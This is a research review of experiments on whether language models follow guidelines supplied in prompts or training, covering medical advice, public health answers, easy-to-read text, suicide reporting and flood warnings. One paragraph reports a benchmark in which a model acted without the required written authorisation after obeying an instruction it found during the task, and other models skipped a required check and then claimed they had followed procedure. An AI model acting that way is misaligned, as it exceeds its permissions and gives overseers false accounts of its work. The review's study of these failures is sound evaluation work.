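The scores are F-scores, which combine precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. The gains can't be attributed to the guidelines alone, because the prompts that contained them also included worked examples and the plain prompt didn't. The plain prompt also didn't state which outcomes the guideline allowed. This may be why PaLM 2 scored almost zero with it, though the researchers don't say.

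Choosing the right treatment didn't guarantee a good answer. Two physicians rated a sample of answers for errors, omissions and possible harm. GPT-4 with the decision tree had a perfect F-score for treatment choice, but its answers averaged only 1.10 out of 2, the lowest of the seven combinations of model and method they rated. The ranking is rough because they saw only seven answers from each combination.

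### Training on guidelines instead

Abonizio and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn guidelines well enough not to need them in the prompt. They took 178 official guidelines from Brazil's health ministry and had four language models rewrite them as paraphrases, encyclopaedia-style articles, and questions with answers, which expanded the text from 5.4 million tokens to about 70 million. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B to predict the rewritten text.

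Half of the guidelines were reserved for testing. The training data included these as paraphrases and articles, but never as questions with answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on this half when retrieval used the search by meaning.

| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | True or false | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain | 59.4 | 27.9 |
| Untrained, with retrieval | 87.9 | 86.7 |
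| Trained, plain | 71.1 | 86.3 |
| Trained, with retrieval | 71.1 | 94.8 |
| Trained and reinforced, plain | 83.9 | 85.4 |
| Trained and reinforced, with retrieval | 94.0 | 93.3 |

On open questions, training and retrieval worked equally well, and using both worked better than either alone. On true-or-false statements, where guessing would score 50%, retrieval worked far better than training. The "reinforced" versions had an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct, reasoned verdicts on statements from the other half of the guidelines. This closed much of the gap, but it also gave the model practice in the same format as the test.

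Retrieval raised the untrained model's score on true-or-false statements to 87.9% but did not improve the trained model's. Abonizio and colleagues suggest that the trained model partly overrode the retrieved text. But training had not made the passages useless, because the same model gained 8.5 points from retrieval on open questions. Training had also made the model worse at following instructions and more inclined to call statements true. Either would lower scores most on a test that requires a verdict, and the reinforcement stage, in which the model practised giving verdicts, fixed the problem.

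Training on the raw guidelines has had weaker results. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 7,747 multiple-choice questions based on 55 decision trees from US cancer guidelines. Putting the relevant tree in the prompt clearly helped most models, and doubled the score of Meditron-70B, an older medical model, from 0.230 to 0.462. Training on the trees gave most models only marginal gains, except for the smaller Meditron-7B, whose score nearly doubled.

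The amount and variety of training text probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Fifty-five decision trees are very little text, whereas the Brazilian model trained on many versions of each rule. Accuracy on open questions was 86.3% when Abonizio and colleagues used four language models to rewrite the guidelines, and 66.3% when they used only one.

The form of the training examples also matters. Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, converted US guidelines into small programs that take a patient's details and return the recommended action. They used the programs to generate training questions, including some that changed one detail and asked how the recommendation would change. On guidelines left out of training, a 9-billion-parameter model chose the right action 58.7% of the time before training, 64.3% after training on more conventional questions and answers,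 and 68.3% after training on the generated questions. The gap between the two kinds of training was widest when a changed detail should have changed the action. The model got both versions of these cases right 35% of the time before training, 41% after conventional training, and 51% after training on the generated questions.

Training on general medical knowledge doesn't replace a specific guideline, and retrieving general knowledge may add little. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) compared the two approaches on US medical licensing questions, using 4-billion-parameter models. Medical fine-tuning helped significantly more than retrieving textbook-style passages, and retrieval made no significant difference to either the general or the medical model. Licensing exams test widely published knowledge, so this result is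 weak evidence about a national guideline that a model may barely have seen.

Medically trained models can still benefit from retrieval, but a single simple search may not be enough. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), four such models averaged 67% both with and without ordinary retrieval. A system that searched and reasoned in several steps raised their average to 75%.

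### Do stronger models gain less?

GPT-5 in the cancer study and GPT-5.2 in the anaesthesia study gained less from the guidelines than weaker models did. These two models may already have learned the guidelines, in which case supplying them will help less as models improve. Or the tests may have left little room for a higher score.

The anaesthesia study can't distinguish between these explanations. Without guidelines, GPT-5.2 already won 97 of 102 comparisons, so adding them could have gained it at most five more wins, however much they improved its answers.

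In the cancer study, Vollmer and colleagues warn that scores near the top of the scale may have compressed the gains of the stronger models. But when they gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, with no search, it scored 4.96 and made nothing up. That was 0.88 points above its plain score, whereas retrieval added only 0.36. The search, rather than the scale or DeepSeek's existing knowledge of the guideline, therefore limited its gain, perhaps because the right chunk came with four less relevant ones or was missing part of the section.

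All five models scored between 4.34 and 4.48 with retrieval, compared with 3.40 to 4.18 without it. If the quality of the retrieved passages caps every model's score at about the same level, models that start with higher scores will gain less. Their higher starting scores reflect knowledge or skill, but a better search could still improve their answers.

The results on the 25 new questions support this reading. DeepSeek, one of the two stronger models on the original questions, gained as much as Mistral. GPT-5 gained about half as many points as Mistral, but it had less room to improve. GPT-5 closed 70% of the gap between its starting score and a perfect 5, and Mistral closed 72%. On the original questions they closed 37% and 59%, so having less room to improve doesn't fully explain GPT-5's smaller gain there. Both patterns are uncertain because there were so few questions.

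Strong models have gaps in their knowledge of national guidelines. Without retrieval, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered between 70% and 80% of the Brazilian test questions correctly, even with GPT-5.2 set to reason at length. With retrieval by meaning, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model beat all three on both tests. The three large models had plenty of room to improve, but Abonizio and colleagues didn't give them the guidelines, so the size of their potential gain is unknown.

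It is unclear whether retrieval helps models that reason at length before answering. Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that such models gain little from it, based on one study in which DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's reasoning models gained little or nothing. In another study in the same review, a European cardiology guideline raised DeepSeek R1's score from 78.9% to 94.7%, and that of ChatGPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way, from 71.1% to 92.1%. The guideline removed about three-quarters of each model's errors. The scores are consistent with a test of as few as 38 questions, and Patel and colleagues judged 25 of the 35 studies to be at high risk of bias.

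Stronger models can also benefit more than weaker ones, because a model has to be good enough to use the text it is given. LLaMA-13b barely improved with the COVID-19 guideline, while GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, reached a perfect score. In a sleep-medicine study that Patel and colleagues reviewed, retrieval lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B by 7.1%. It raised accuracy by 6.1% instead when the researchers split the source text by its table of contents and combined a keyword search with a search by meaning.

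## Do guidelines improve text written for patients and the public?

Nobody has yet shown convincingly that guidelines improve this kind of text. Models correctly answer far more multiple-choice questions about public health guidance when the guidance is in the prompt, but the main study of this didn't test whether their written answers improve too. The few experiments that compare text written with and without rules are small. In one, two of three models wrote less complete leaflets when they had an official guideline. In another, the scores couldn't show whether the text followed the rules.

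### Public health questions

In *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 7,929 questions about 687 UK government documents, on topics such as vaccination, food safety and radiation. For each question, software searched 5,358 passages from the documents and put up to ten of them in the prompt. The software combined a keyword search with a search by meaning, as in the German cancer study. The best version of the search ranked the right passage first for 80% of questions and in the top ten for 99%.

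The comparison without guidance comes from an earlier study by many of the same researchers, *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the questions as a test called PubHealthBench. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B write each question with one right answer and six wrong ones, then tested 24 models. They also asked for written answers to 760 of the questions, which an automatic judge marked as consistent with the guidance or not.

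| Model | Multiple choice, plain | Multiple choice, with guidance | Share of errors removed | Written answers, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.4% | 99.5% | 96% | 41% |
| Phi-4-14B | 86.1% | 98.9% | 92% | 39% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 82.7% | 98.9% | 94% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0% | 97.9% | 90% | 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.2% | 95.6% | 84% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.6% | 66.4% | 36% | 18% |

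The scores with guidance are each model's best from 12 search settings, which inflates them slightly, but the gains are far too large for that to matter. Llama-3.1-8B, the small model used in *CrisiText*, scored 97.9% with guidance, compared with 92.5% for GPT-4.5 without it and 88% for people with a search engine and about two minutes per question. Even with guidance, Gemma-3-1B got a third of the questions wrong, so, like LLaMA-13b in the COVID-19 study, it was probably too weak to make full use of the text.

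Some of the gain may come from how the questions were made. Experts checked 800 of them, and Harris and colleagues estimated that about 5.5% of the full set were ambiguous or invalid, usually because two answers were equally good. Even a perfect model would have to guess on those questions, so the researchers put the highest achievable score at about 97%. With guidance, eight of the 11 models clearly exceeded that. Presumably the guidance passage indicated which of two defensible answers the question writer had in mind, so that part of the gain would not help a member of the public.

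Written answers are much harder for models than multiple choice. Without guidance, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right option 80% of the time but wrote an acceptable answer only 19% of the time. The best model, OpenAI's o1, reached 74% on written answers. The main faults were leaving out guidance or contradicting it, and o1's errors often concerned the timing of an intervention. A passage that gives the right timing should prevent many of these errors, so guidance could plausibly help more with written answers than with multiple choice.

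Feldman and colleagues didn't test whether guidelines improve this kind of text, because their models always answered with retrieved passages, up to 15 per prompt. GPT-OSS-120B then judged each answer against only the passage that the question came from. Medium and large models typically passed on completeness and on clarity about 88% to 97% of the time. They did much worse on faithfulness, which required an answer to add nothing that wasn't in that passage, and the best model passed 64% of the time.

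An answer can fail on faithfulness without breaking the guidance. Suppose someone in Millbrook asks how long to boil tap water after the flood, and the passage says one minute. An answer that adds "store it in a clean, covered container" fails, even if that advice comes from another official passage in the prompt. The score is useful because extra advice can obscure the main point, but it doesn't measure compliance with the guidance as a whole. The judge also scored factual consistency, which would be more useful, but its verdicts barely agreed with those of two human reviewers (kappas of 0.06 and 0.17).

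Feldman and colleagues conclude that the multiple-choice gains largely carry over to written answers, but their experiment had no plain condition for comparison. The 2025 scores can't serve as one, because they come from a different judge, which saw six passages and gave one overall verdict. The closest the experiment comes to evidence is a sharp fall in faithfulness when the search ranked the right passage lower. This suggests that better retrieval makes answers more focused, although questions that are hard to search for may also be hard to answer.

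Guidelines may improve advice for the public less than advice for clinicians, because models already score higher on it and have less room to improve. Without being given the guidelines, Llama-3.3-70B scored 91.7% on multiple-choice questions about guidance for the public and 84.9% on questions about clinical guidance. Written answers leave more room for improvement, since even o1 scored only 86% on guidance for the public.

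### A leaflet on diabetic kidney disease

In *Comparison of artificial intelligence-generated and physician-generated patient education materials*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared text written with and without a guideline, and the guideline made some of the text worse. In September 2024 they asked GPT-4o and two Chinese models, ERNIE Bot 4.0 and ChatGLM4, for a leaflet on early diabetic kidney disease. Each model wrote one leaflet from the prompt alone and another after the researchers uploaded the American Diabetes Association's guideline as a PDF. Seven kidney and diabetes specialists rated the leaflets for accuracy, completeness and safety, without knowing which came from a model.

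The guideline made no significant difference to ERNIE Bot's leaflet. With the guideline, GPT-4o's leaflet was less complete (*p* = 0.0156), and ChatGLM4's was less complete (*p* = 0.0213) and scored lower on safety (*p* = 0.0300). The experts still agreed that none of the leaflets would harm patients.

GPT-4o's *p*-value probably means that all seven experts found its leaflet more complete without the guideline. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for data that weren't normally distributed. With seven raters, the smallest *p*-value this test can give is 2/2<sup>7</sup>, or 0.0156, and it gives that value only when every rater scores the same leaflet higher.

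But all seven experts read the same two leaflets, so their agreement shows only that one was better than the other. It doesn't show that GPT-4o would write a worse leaflet with the guideline if asked again. With one leaflet per condition, we can't tell how much of the difference is luck.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models read the PDF badly and lost text or context. This is plausible, since text extraction also garbled some tables in the German stroke study. The guideline itself doesn't seem to be the problem, because a kidney specialist used it to write one of the two leaflets the experts rated highest. ERNIE Bot wrote the other without the guideline. Of 50 people with diabetes who compared the two, 30 thought ERNIE Bot's was at least as good.

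Another possibility is that the models followed the guideline too closely. The association writes it for clinicians, so a model that kept to it might leave out everyday advice the experts expected in a leaflet. The experts gave general ratings and didn't report on each recommendation, so compliance could have gone up while completeness went down.

### Plain wording and missing content

Rules about form can also make a model leave out content. In *Evaluation of Prompts to Simplify Cardiovascular Disease Information*, Mishra, Sarraju and colleagues (2024) put 25 questions about preventing heart disease to GPT-4, using four prompts. They ran each prompt three times, and two cardiologists counted a question as complete only if all three answers got full marks on a checklist.

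| Prompt | Complete | Median reading level (US grade) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 80% | 13.4 |
| Plain language | 32% | 9.7 |
| Plain language, with a sample text | 32% | 3.8 |
| Plain language, with key points to cover | 100% | 8.0 |

Asking for plain language made the answers easier to read but much less complete. Also giving the model key points to include made the answers complete, and they were even easier to read than with the plain-language instruction alone. The perfect score for completeness is less impressive because the key points came from the researchers, not an agency, and probably matched the checklist closely. Still, an agency that gives a model style rules would be wise to also list the facts the text must include.

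GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may lose less content, but reading level is still a problem. Amin, Skaggs and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlocking the Ability of Generative Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Communication* that models often miss the specific reading level requested in a prompt. In *Quality of AI-generated exercise awareness messages for older adults*, three models wrote at a grade 10 to 11 level, above the grade 6 to 8 level recommended for patients.

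### Easy-to-read Spanish

Easy-to-read guidelines are stricter than ordinary plain-language guidelines because they are meant for people with intellectual disabilities or difficulty reading. In *CardiffNLP at CLEARS-2025*, Ayesh, Gutiérrez-Rolón and Alva-Manchego (2025) tested rules from Spanish and European easy-to-read guidelines while preparing for a competition to simplify news from Spanish town councils. Under these rules, writers should put one idea in each sentence, use the present tense where possible, and avoid semicolons, metaphors and the passive voice.

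The researchers tested prompts with and without the rules on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They compared each output with a human-written reference and with the original article, using cosine similarity between embeddings of the whole texts. For Llama, they also reported the Fernández-Huerta score, a measure of Spanish readability on which higher numbers mean easier text.

| Measure | Llama, no rules | Llama, rules | Gemma, no rules | Gemma, rules | Reference |
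|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to reference | 0.814 | 0.722 | 0.800 | 0.805 | – |
| Similarity to original | 0.802 | 0.738 | 0.791 | 0.787 | 0.846 |
| Readability | 87.8 | 93.5 | – | – | 80.8 |

Gemma's similarity to the reference rose by a negligible 0.005. It rose another 0.034 with the next prompt, which was in Spanish instead of English and differed in other ways too.

Llama's lower score against the references may partly reflect compliance with the rules. The references were plain-language texts for general readers, not easy-to-read ones. Llama's text was already easier to read than the references without the rules, and it became easier still with them. We should expect a model that follows stricter rules than the reference writer did to produce text that differs more from the reference.

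Llama's text also became less similar to the original articles, which could mean that it lost content. In one printed example, about a weekend of events at a museum in Alicante, the version written with the rules leaves out every date and time. It also uses a compound past tense, which the rules say to avoid. The similarity score doesn't distinguish good simplification from missing facts, and there was probably some of both here.

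The rules may not have caused the missing dates. The prompt without the rules opened by telling the model to include names and dates and not to alter or remove them. Ayesh and colleagues dropped that sentence from the opening when they added the rules, although similar instructions remained later in the prompt.

Easy-to-read guidelines also cover layout, such as splitting a sentence across lines so that each line is easy to take in. Neither score measures this, because software that prepares text for an embedding usually treats a line break like any other space, and the readability formula uses only syllables per word and sentences per 100 words. The list of rules in the prompt didn't mention layout either, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether the models can follow layout rules.

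The competition's scoring gave teams a reason not to write clearly. Moreno, Sanchez-Gomez and colleagues normally follow an international plain-language standard, but in *HULAT-UC3M @ CLEARS2025 Subtask 1* (2025) they found no clear sign that the reference texts followed it. They held back their usual rewriting because clearer text would have scored lower on similarity, and they told their model to keep key words from the original. Their entry ranked first on similarity and last on readability.

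### The Clear Communication Index

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's Clear Communication Index is both a guideline and a scoring sheet, so scoring a text with it requires no reference text. According to *Cross-cultural adaptation of the Clear Communication Index to Brazilian Portuguese*, the agency developed it partly to implement a federal law on plain writing, and writers can use it to draft new material or assess existing material.

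Its 20 yes/no items cover seven areas: the main message and call to action, language, information design, the state of the science, recommended behaviour, numbers, and risk. The items are fairly concrete, such as whether the main message comes at the beginning, whether it is in the active voice, and whether readers have to do any arithmetic.

Pasting the Index into a prompt would preserve information that is lost when researchers condense a long document into a few instructions. It might also help where human-written examples are poor. Mani and colleagues found that only 11% of the state health departments' COVID-19 web pages scored above the pass mark of 90. Of all the materials they reviewed, 92% failed to explain what authorities did and didn't know. A model trained on pages like these probably won't mention uncertainty unless it is prompted to.

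Using the same sheet to instruct and score the model lets it satisfy an item without helping anyone. A flood leaflet could say "Experts do not know everything about floods" and arguably meet the item on what authorities know. A leaflet could also pass while recommending the wrong action, so someone would have to check the advice separately.

Small improvements could also be hard to detect, because even trained raters don't always agree. In *Validation of the Simplified Chinese Clear Communication Index Using Diabetes Education Materials*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 12 raters for three weeks to use a 12-item Chinese version of the index. The raters' agreement (kappa) was 0.62, compared with 0.94 for Mani and colleagues' two reviewers. The 30 web pages from Chinese health agencies averaged only 54 out of 100, so human writers again left plenty of room for improvement.

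No published study seems to have put the Index in a model's writing prompt and compared the results with those from a plain prompt. This is surprising, because the Index is short and has its own scoring method.

### Reporting on suicide

The same gap exists for guidelines on reporting suicide. Researchers have given these guidelines to models to score articles, but apparently not to write them. The guidelines matter because detailed or sensational coverage can lead to more suicides, while stories about coping with a crisis seem to reduce suicidal thoughts. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* lists recommendations including saying where to get help, leaving out the method and location, and not attributing a suicide to a single cause.

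In *Applying language models for suicide prevention* (2025), Elyoseph, Levkovich and colleagues turned the World Health Organization's guidelines into yes/no questions. GPT-4, Claude Opus and two psychology students each used them to score 40 Hebrew newspaper articles. The students' agreement with each other was 0.92, measured by an intraclass correlation on which 1 is perfect. GPT-4's agreement with the two students was 0.81 and 0.87, and Claude's was 0.73 and 0.78. Claude tended to rate the articles as less compliant than the students did.

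A model that can spot a breach in someone else's article may still commit one in its own. In the tests of revised clinical guidelines, models often recognised a change without fully applying it. Writing about suicide also takes some judgement. A journalist can check whether an article names a helpline, but it is harder to tell when a sympathetic portrait starts to romanticise a death.

*OC17*, a conference abstract, describes a plan to rate 825 texts about suicide written by GPT-4, Grok and ERNIE. The prompts vary the topic and the style, from broadsheet news to teenage fiction. As described, the prompts don't vary whether the model receives reporting guidelines, so the study would measure how well the models do by default, but not the effect of the guidelines.

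### Translating earthquake advice

Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026), in *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, did vary the instructions, but the rules came from the model itself. They asked ChatGPT to translate Australian advice on surviving an earthquake into Chinese and Spanish, then to list the features of the best warning texts in each language and revise its translations accordingly.

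The plain translations contained dangerous mistakes. The English text warns people not to rely on a doorway for protection unless they know it is strong. The Spanish translation used the word for "door", and only 44% of the Spanish-speaking students who read it understood that they shouldn't shelter under the frame. The revised version corrected this to "door frame". In Chinese, "drop to the ground" suggested lying face down to many readers, and the revised version kept the phrase.

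Ayvazyan and colleagues call the revised translations a marked improvement. They judged this themselves by checking the phrases that had caused trouble, and didn't repeat the comprehension test. They had also picked passages with apparent errors, so almost any second attempt would probably fix some of them. Asking ChatGPT to revise its translation without listing any rules would have shown whether the rules helped. By April 2025, six months after the first translations, ChatGPT was writing "door frame" in response to the plain prompt.

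## Why do models break rules they have been given?

A model can have a rule in its prompt, or in a document it can search, and still write a message that breaks it. Take one rule from FEMA's flood page, which is to stay off bridges over fast-moving water. Suppose River Street crosses the Alder River, so the Millbrook warning ought to include that advice. It could go missing at five points:

- The search doesn't retrieve it. It returns passages on evacuation and higher ground, but not the one on bridges.
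- The model doesn't recognise it as relevant. The passage is in the prompt, but the description of the event says only that River Street crosses the river and never uses the word "bridge".
- The model doesn't apply it. If asked, it would say that the rule covers River Street, but it leaves bridges out of the warning.
- Another rule outweighs it. The warning has to fit into 90 characters, so the model keeps "Move to higher ground" and drops the bridges.
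- It gets lost among many. The prompt contains 80 rules, and the model obeys 78 of them.

All five causes produce a warning that doesn't mention bridges, so a compliance score alone isn't enough to tell which one is responsible. They need different remedies, since a better search won't help if the model already had the rule and didn't follow it.

### Finding the rule that applies

Ordinary retrieval can miss a rule that applies, because the rule may not resemble the request. A description of water in Eastside will match passages about floods, but not a general rule such as "name the office that is sending the message".

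Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, tested this on Wikipedia's policy on neutral writing, which they split into more than 100 rules. In their example, a sentence describes a political group in disputed terms. A search by similarity finds advice on describing political movements, but the rule that applies is to attribute disputed descriptions to whoever makes them. DeepSeek-V4 rewrote 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had challenged, and an automatic judge decided whether each rewrite fixed the problem.

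| Rules in the prompt | Sentences fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| Passages found by similarity | 55.1% to 60.8% |
| All the rules | 63.5% |
| Only rules that a model judged applicable, one at a time | 68.2% |

Giving the model rules helped far more than changing how the rules were chosen. The last two rows differ by only about five sentences, which could be chance, although the order was the same with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B. It would be sensible for Harlow County to put the general writing rules in every prompt and use retrieval only for advice on particular hazards.

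Better selection of rules helped less when the model had to combine several. Sun and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V4 whether basketball trades were legal under the league's labour agreement. It got 42.9% right with no rules and 44.2% with the applicable rules. On problems with a single trade, the score rose from 54.1% to 65.6%, so it must have fallen on the more complicated problems. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which tested models on reviewing confidentiality agreements, also found that picking out relevant paragraphs worked little better than supplying the whole contract. Turning ambiguous wording into conditions the model could check was harder.

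A model may rely on keywords even when it has been given the right text. In *SafePyramid* (2026), models checked conversations against written policies, and a common error was to match a word without checking who had said it or what the rule covered. A model that does this might apply the bridge rule to a dry road called Bridge Street and fail to apply it on River Street, where it is needed.

Models also overlook rules that matter only because other rules depend on them. *RuleTrek* (2026) includes a tax case in which overlooking prerequisite rules affected later calculations. In a flood guideline, the prerequisite might be the definition of a flash flood, which determines whether the advice to move immediately applies.

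### Recognising advice without giving it

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* is the largest test of the difference between recognising a rule and acting on it. It covers 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines, published in nine countries and regions and by two international organisations. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation between a patient and a clinician around each recommendation. The researchers then gave two tasks to eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025. In the detection task, a model read the whole conversation and identified any recommendations in it. In the adherence task, the conversation stopped just before the clinician gave the recommendation, and the model wrote the next reply.

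The models detected between 71.1% and 89.6% of the recommendations, but their own replies included only 21.8% to 63.2% of them. Llama3-8B and GPT-5 detected almost the same share, 79.4% and 79.5%, but Llama3-8B included the fewest (21.8%) and GPT-5 the most (63.2%). The gap was wider for 6,632 recommendations where a mistake or delay could cause death or severe harm within hours or days. Every model detected a larger share of these but included a smaller share, with GPT-5 at 61.3% and Llama3-8B at 16.7%.

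The test doesn't quite show a gap between knowing and doing, which is how the researchers describe the result. A model can detect a recommendation in a conversation without having known it beforehand. In the adherence task, nobody showed the models the guideline or told them to follow one, so some failures may be failures of memory. Others may be reasonable replies, such as asking the patient another question first. Human reviewers judged about 44% of a sample of replies to be partly adherent, while the automatic judge had to mark each one pass or fail.

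The benchmark is therefore good evidence that recognising advice is easier than producing it unprompted. A model that recognises "Stay off bridges" as good advice in a finished warning may still leave it out when writing one. But the benchmark can't show how often a model ignores a guideline in its prompt.

*HANDBOOK.md* (2026) documents that failure in office work rather than public messages. The models had to follow long handbooks of rules while they carried out tasks. In one trial, a model looked for written authorisation from two named people, noted that there was none, and went ahead anyway. It had found every fact it needed, but it followed an official-sounding instruction it came across during the task instead of the rule. Other models skipped a required check and then reported that they had followed the procedure, so the county shouldn't rely on a model's own assurance that its warning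 complies.

### Exceptions, priorities and contradictions

A model can break a rule by missing an exception that reverses what the rule requires. A flood guideline might tell people to leave their building unless fast water already surrounds it, in which case they should go upstairs. A message that leaves out the exception would tell people in a surrounded building to go out into the water.

*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle such rules, using 96 written scenarios. The rules began as simple if-then rules from sources such as government reports, contracts and how-to guides, and language models then added conditions, exceptions, conflicts and priorities. Each scenario depended on five of the 200 rules in the prompt. Eleven models answered a question about each scenario and cited the rules they had used, and an automatic judge scored the answers out of 100.

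GPT-5.5 had the highest average (53.8) when all five rules came from the same source, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest (50.3) when they came from several. Exceptions were the hardest type of complication. Models correctly applied rules with an added exception 34.6% of the time, compared with 42.7% for rules with an added conflict.

Models had trouble both finding the relevant rules and applying them. Of the answers that cited all five relevant rules, 65.6% misapplied a cited rule, and 57.0% mishandled an exception or conflict. Removing the 195 irrelevant rules from the prompt raised MiniMax-M2.7's score from 25.4 to 40.5, still less than half of the available marks.

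Writing a flood warning should be easier than the test Yu and colleagues ran. They switched off the models' reasoning where they could, and their rules are more convoluted than anything on FEMA's flood page. Average scores also fell from 68.1 when the argument had two steps to 31.2 when it had four, and deciding whether to send people in Eastside upstairs probably takes one or two.

Telling a model to watch for exceptions can make it apply exceptions that don't hold. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 68 cases about certifying a fictional spacecraft, under rules in which one "unless" overrides another. The model made seven errors, all of which wrongly denied an exemption or approval. When the researchers repeated those seven cases ten times each, the model got every run wrong. A revised prompt that told it to consider each exemption separately cut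 the wrongful denials to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals. *SafePyramid* reports a similar fault: models applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, and missed the context that ruled it out.

About a month later, most of the original spacecraft errors had disappeared, although the model's name hadn't changed. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells an alternative to using language models for such decisions, so outside replication would be useful. But if they are right, an emergency office needs to repeat its tests regularly even when it hasn't changed anything itself.

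Models can also make mistakes when several rules apply at once, even if the rules involve no elaborate logic. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tested nine models on customer questions to which more than one company policy applied. Their error rates ranged from 15.9% to 49.3%. Some errors were about what to include in a reply, and others were about conditions that had to be met first.

When two rules contradict each other, the model has to break one. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models 444 sets of rules that were impossible to satisfy. The models tended to include the word "telephone" even when told to avoid the letter "e", but they tended to obey a ban on digits even when told to include numbers with a given total. Neither requirements nor bans always took precedence, so an agency can't easily predict which of its conflicting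 rules a model will break.

The experts' advice to convey seriousness conflicts in the same way with the *CrisiText* ban on the word "dangerous". If the county uses both, it should state in its prompt which has priority.

### How many rules can a model follow at once?

Small error rates add up. Suppose a model obeys each rule 98% of the time, and breaking one rule makes it no more or less likely to break another. The probability that it obeys all 20 rules is

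0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.67

A third of the model's warnings would break at least one rule. For 95% of warnings to comply fully, the model would have to obey each rule about 99.7% of the time.

If we don't assume that mistakes are independent, the share of fully compliant warnings could be anywhere from 60% to 98%. It would be 98% if the same 2% of warnings broke every rule, and 60% if no warning contained more than one mistake, because 20 × 2% = 40% of warnings would then have one.

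Real rules aren't independent, partly because several can depend on the same feature of the text. Vasileva found that most failures were nearly unrelated, but an essay with the wrong number of sentences failed every rule that relied on the count. Similarly, a warning about the wrong event will probably also give the wrong location, time and advice.

Rules also compete for space, since every street name or time in the Millbrook warning leaves fewer characters for the rest. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, cites a coding experiment in which two models kept every line to 79 characters 97% and 99% of the time when that was the only rule. With five other style rules, those rates fell to 2% and 20%. A model that obeys a rule 98% of the time when it is the only one may do much worse when it has to obey 19 others in the same message.

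In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (July 2026) measured the combined effect by asking five models for short essays that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules. Five of the rules set the word count, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule, and the table shows the percentage of essays that obeyed them all.

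| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

No essay obeyed all the rules when there were 120 or 160.

Having more rules to break doesn't fully explain how steeply these figures fall. With 10 rules, Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed all of them in 93.8% of its essays. If its failures were independent, it obeyed each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 77% of its essays would have obeyed all 40 rules, but only 23.8% did. The added rules were about single words and should have been easier than the original five, so the model probably became worse at obeying each rule as the list grew.

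Vasileva's rules were harder, and the models failed with far fewer of them. The 15 models had to obey up to 12 rules at once, drawn from 36 types, such as avoiding a letter or making each sentence longer than the last. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, obeyed all its rules less than half the time once it had seven, and twelve of the models fell below half with three or fewer. Asking models to plan before writing made no consistent difference.

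When given eight rules, the models obeyed each one 41% of the time on average, and all eight 5.7% of the time. If every model had a 41% chance of obeying each rule, independently of the others, all eight would be obeyed less than 0.1% of the time. The actual rate is higher because the average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy rules with hard ones, and the strong models produced many of the successes.

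Models reached their limit at seven rules in one experiment and at several dozen in another, so the number of rules is a poor measure of difficulty. The kind of rule also matters. In Vasileva's tests, compliance with rules about structure, such as word and paragraph counts, fell twice as fast as compliance with rules about particular words. This suggests that a long list of rules for a warning will weaken compliance with a 360-character limit more than compliance with a ban on "FLD".

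In an October 2026 paper, Kutomanov tried to make the number of rules meaningful by using rules of equal difficulty. Each rule told the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless list of words. The paper estimates that GPT-4o mini, the model that wrote the *CrisiText* warnings, can follow about 37 rules at 95% accuracy. The estimate falls to 18 or 19 when every word needs replacing.

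Kutomanov estimated how much each extra rule lowers the odds of a correct replacement, added up these losses over the whole list, and calculated how many rules it would take for the total to use up the model's margin above 95%. By the same formula, with 37 rules and the same ideal conditions, any single replacement would still be correct far more than 95% of the time. The estimate could be useful for comparing models, but it doesn't mean that a county can safely put 37 rules in a prompt.

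### Format, position and length

The layout of the rules made little difference to most models in Eliav's experiment. Switching from plain text to headings and bullet points usually changed the share of rules obeyed by no more than two or three percentage points. But the share of the 40 rules that Gemini 3.5 Flash obeyed was 18 points lower when they were written as continuous prose. In many of its failures, it printed a fragment of its rule-checking instead of the essay.

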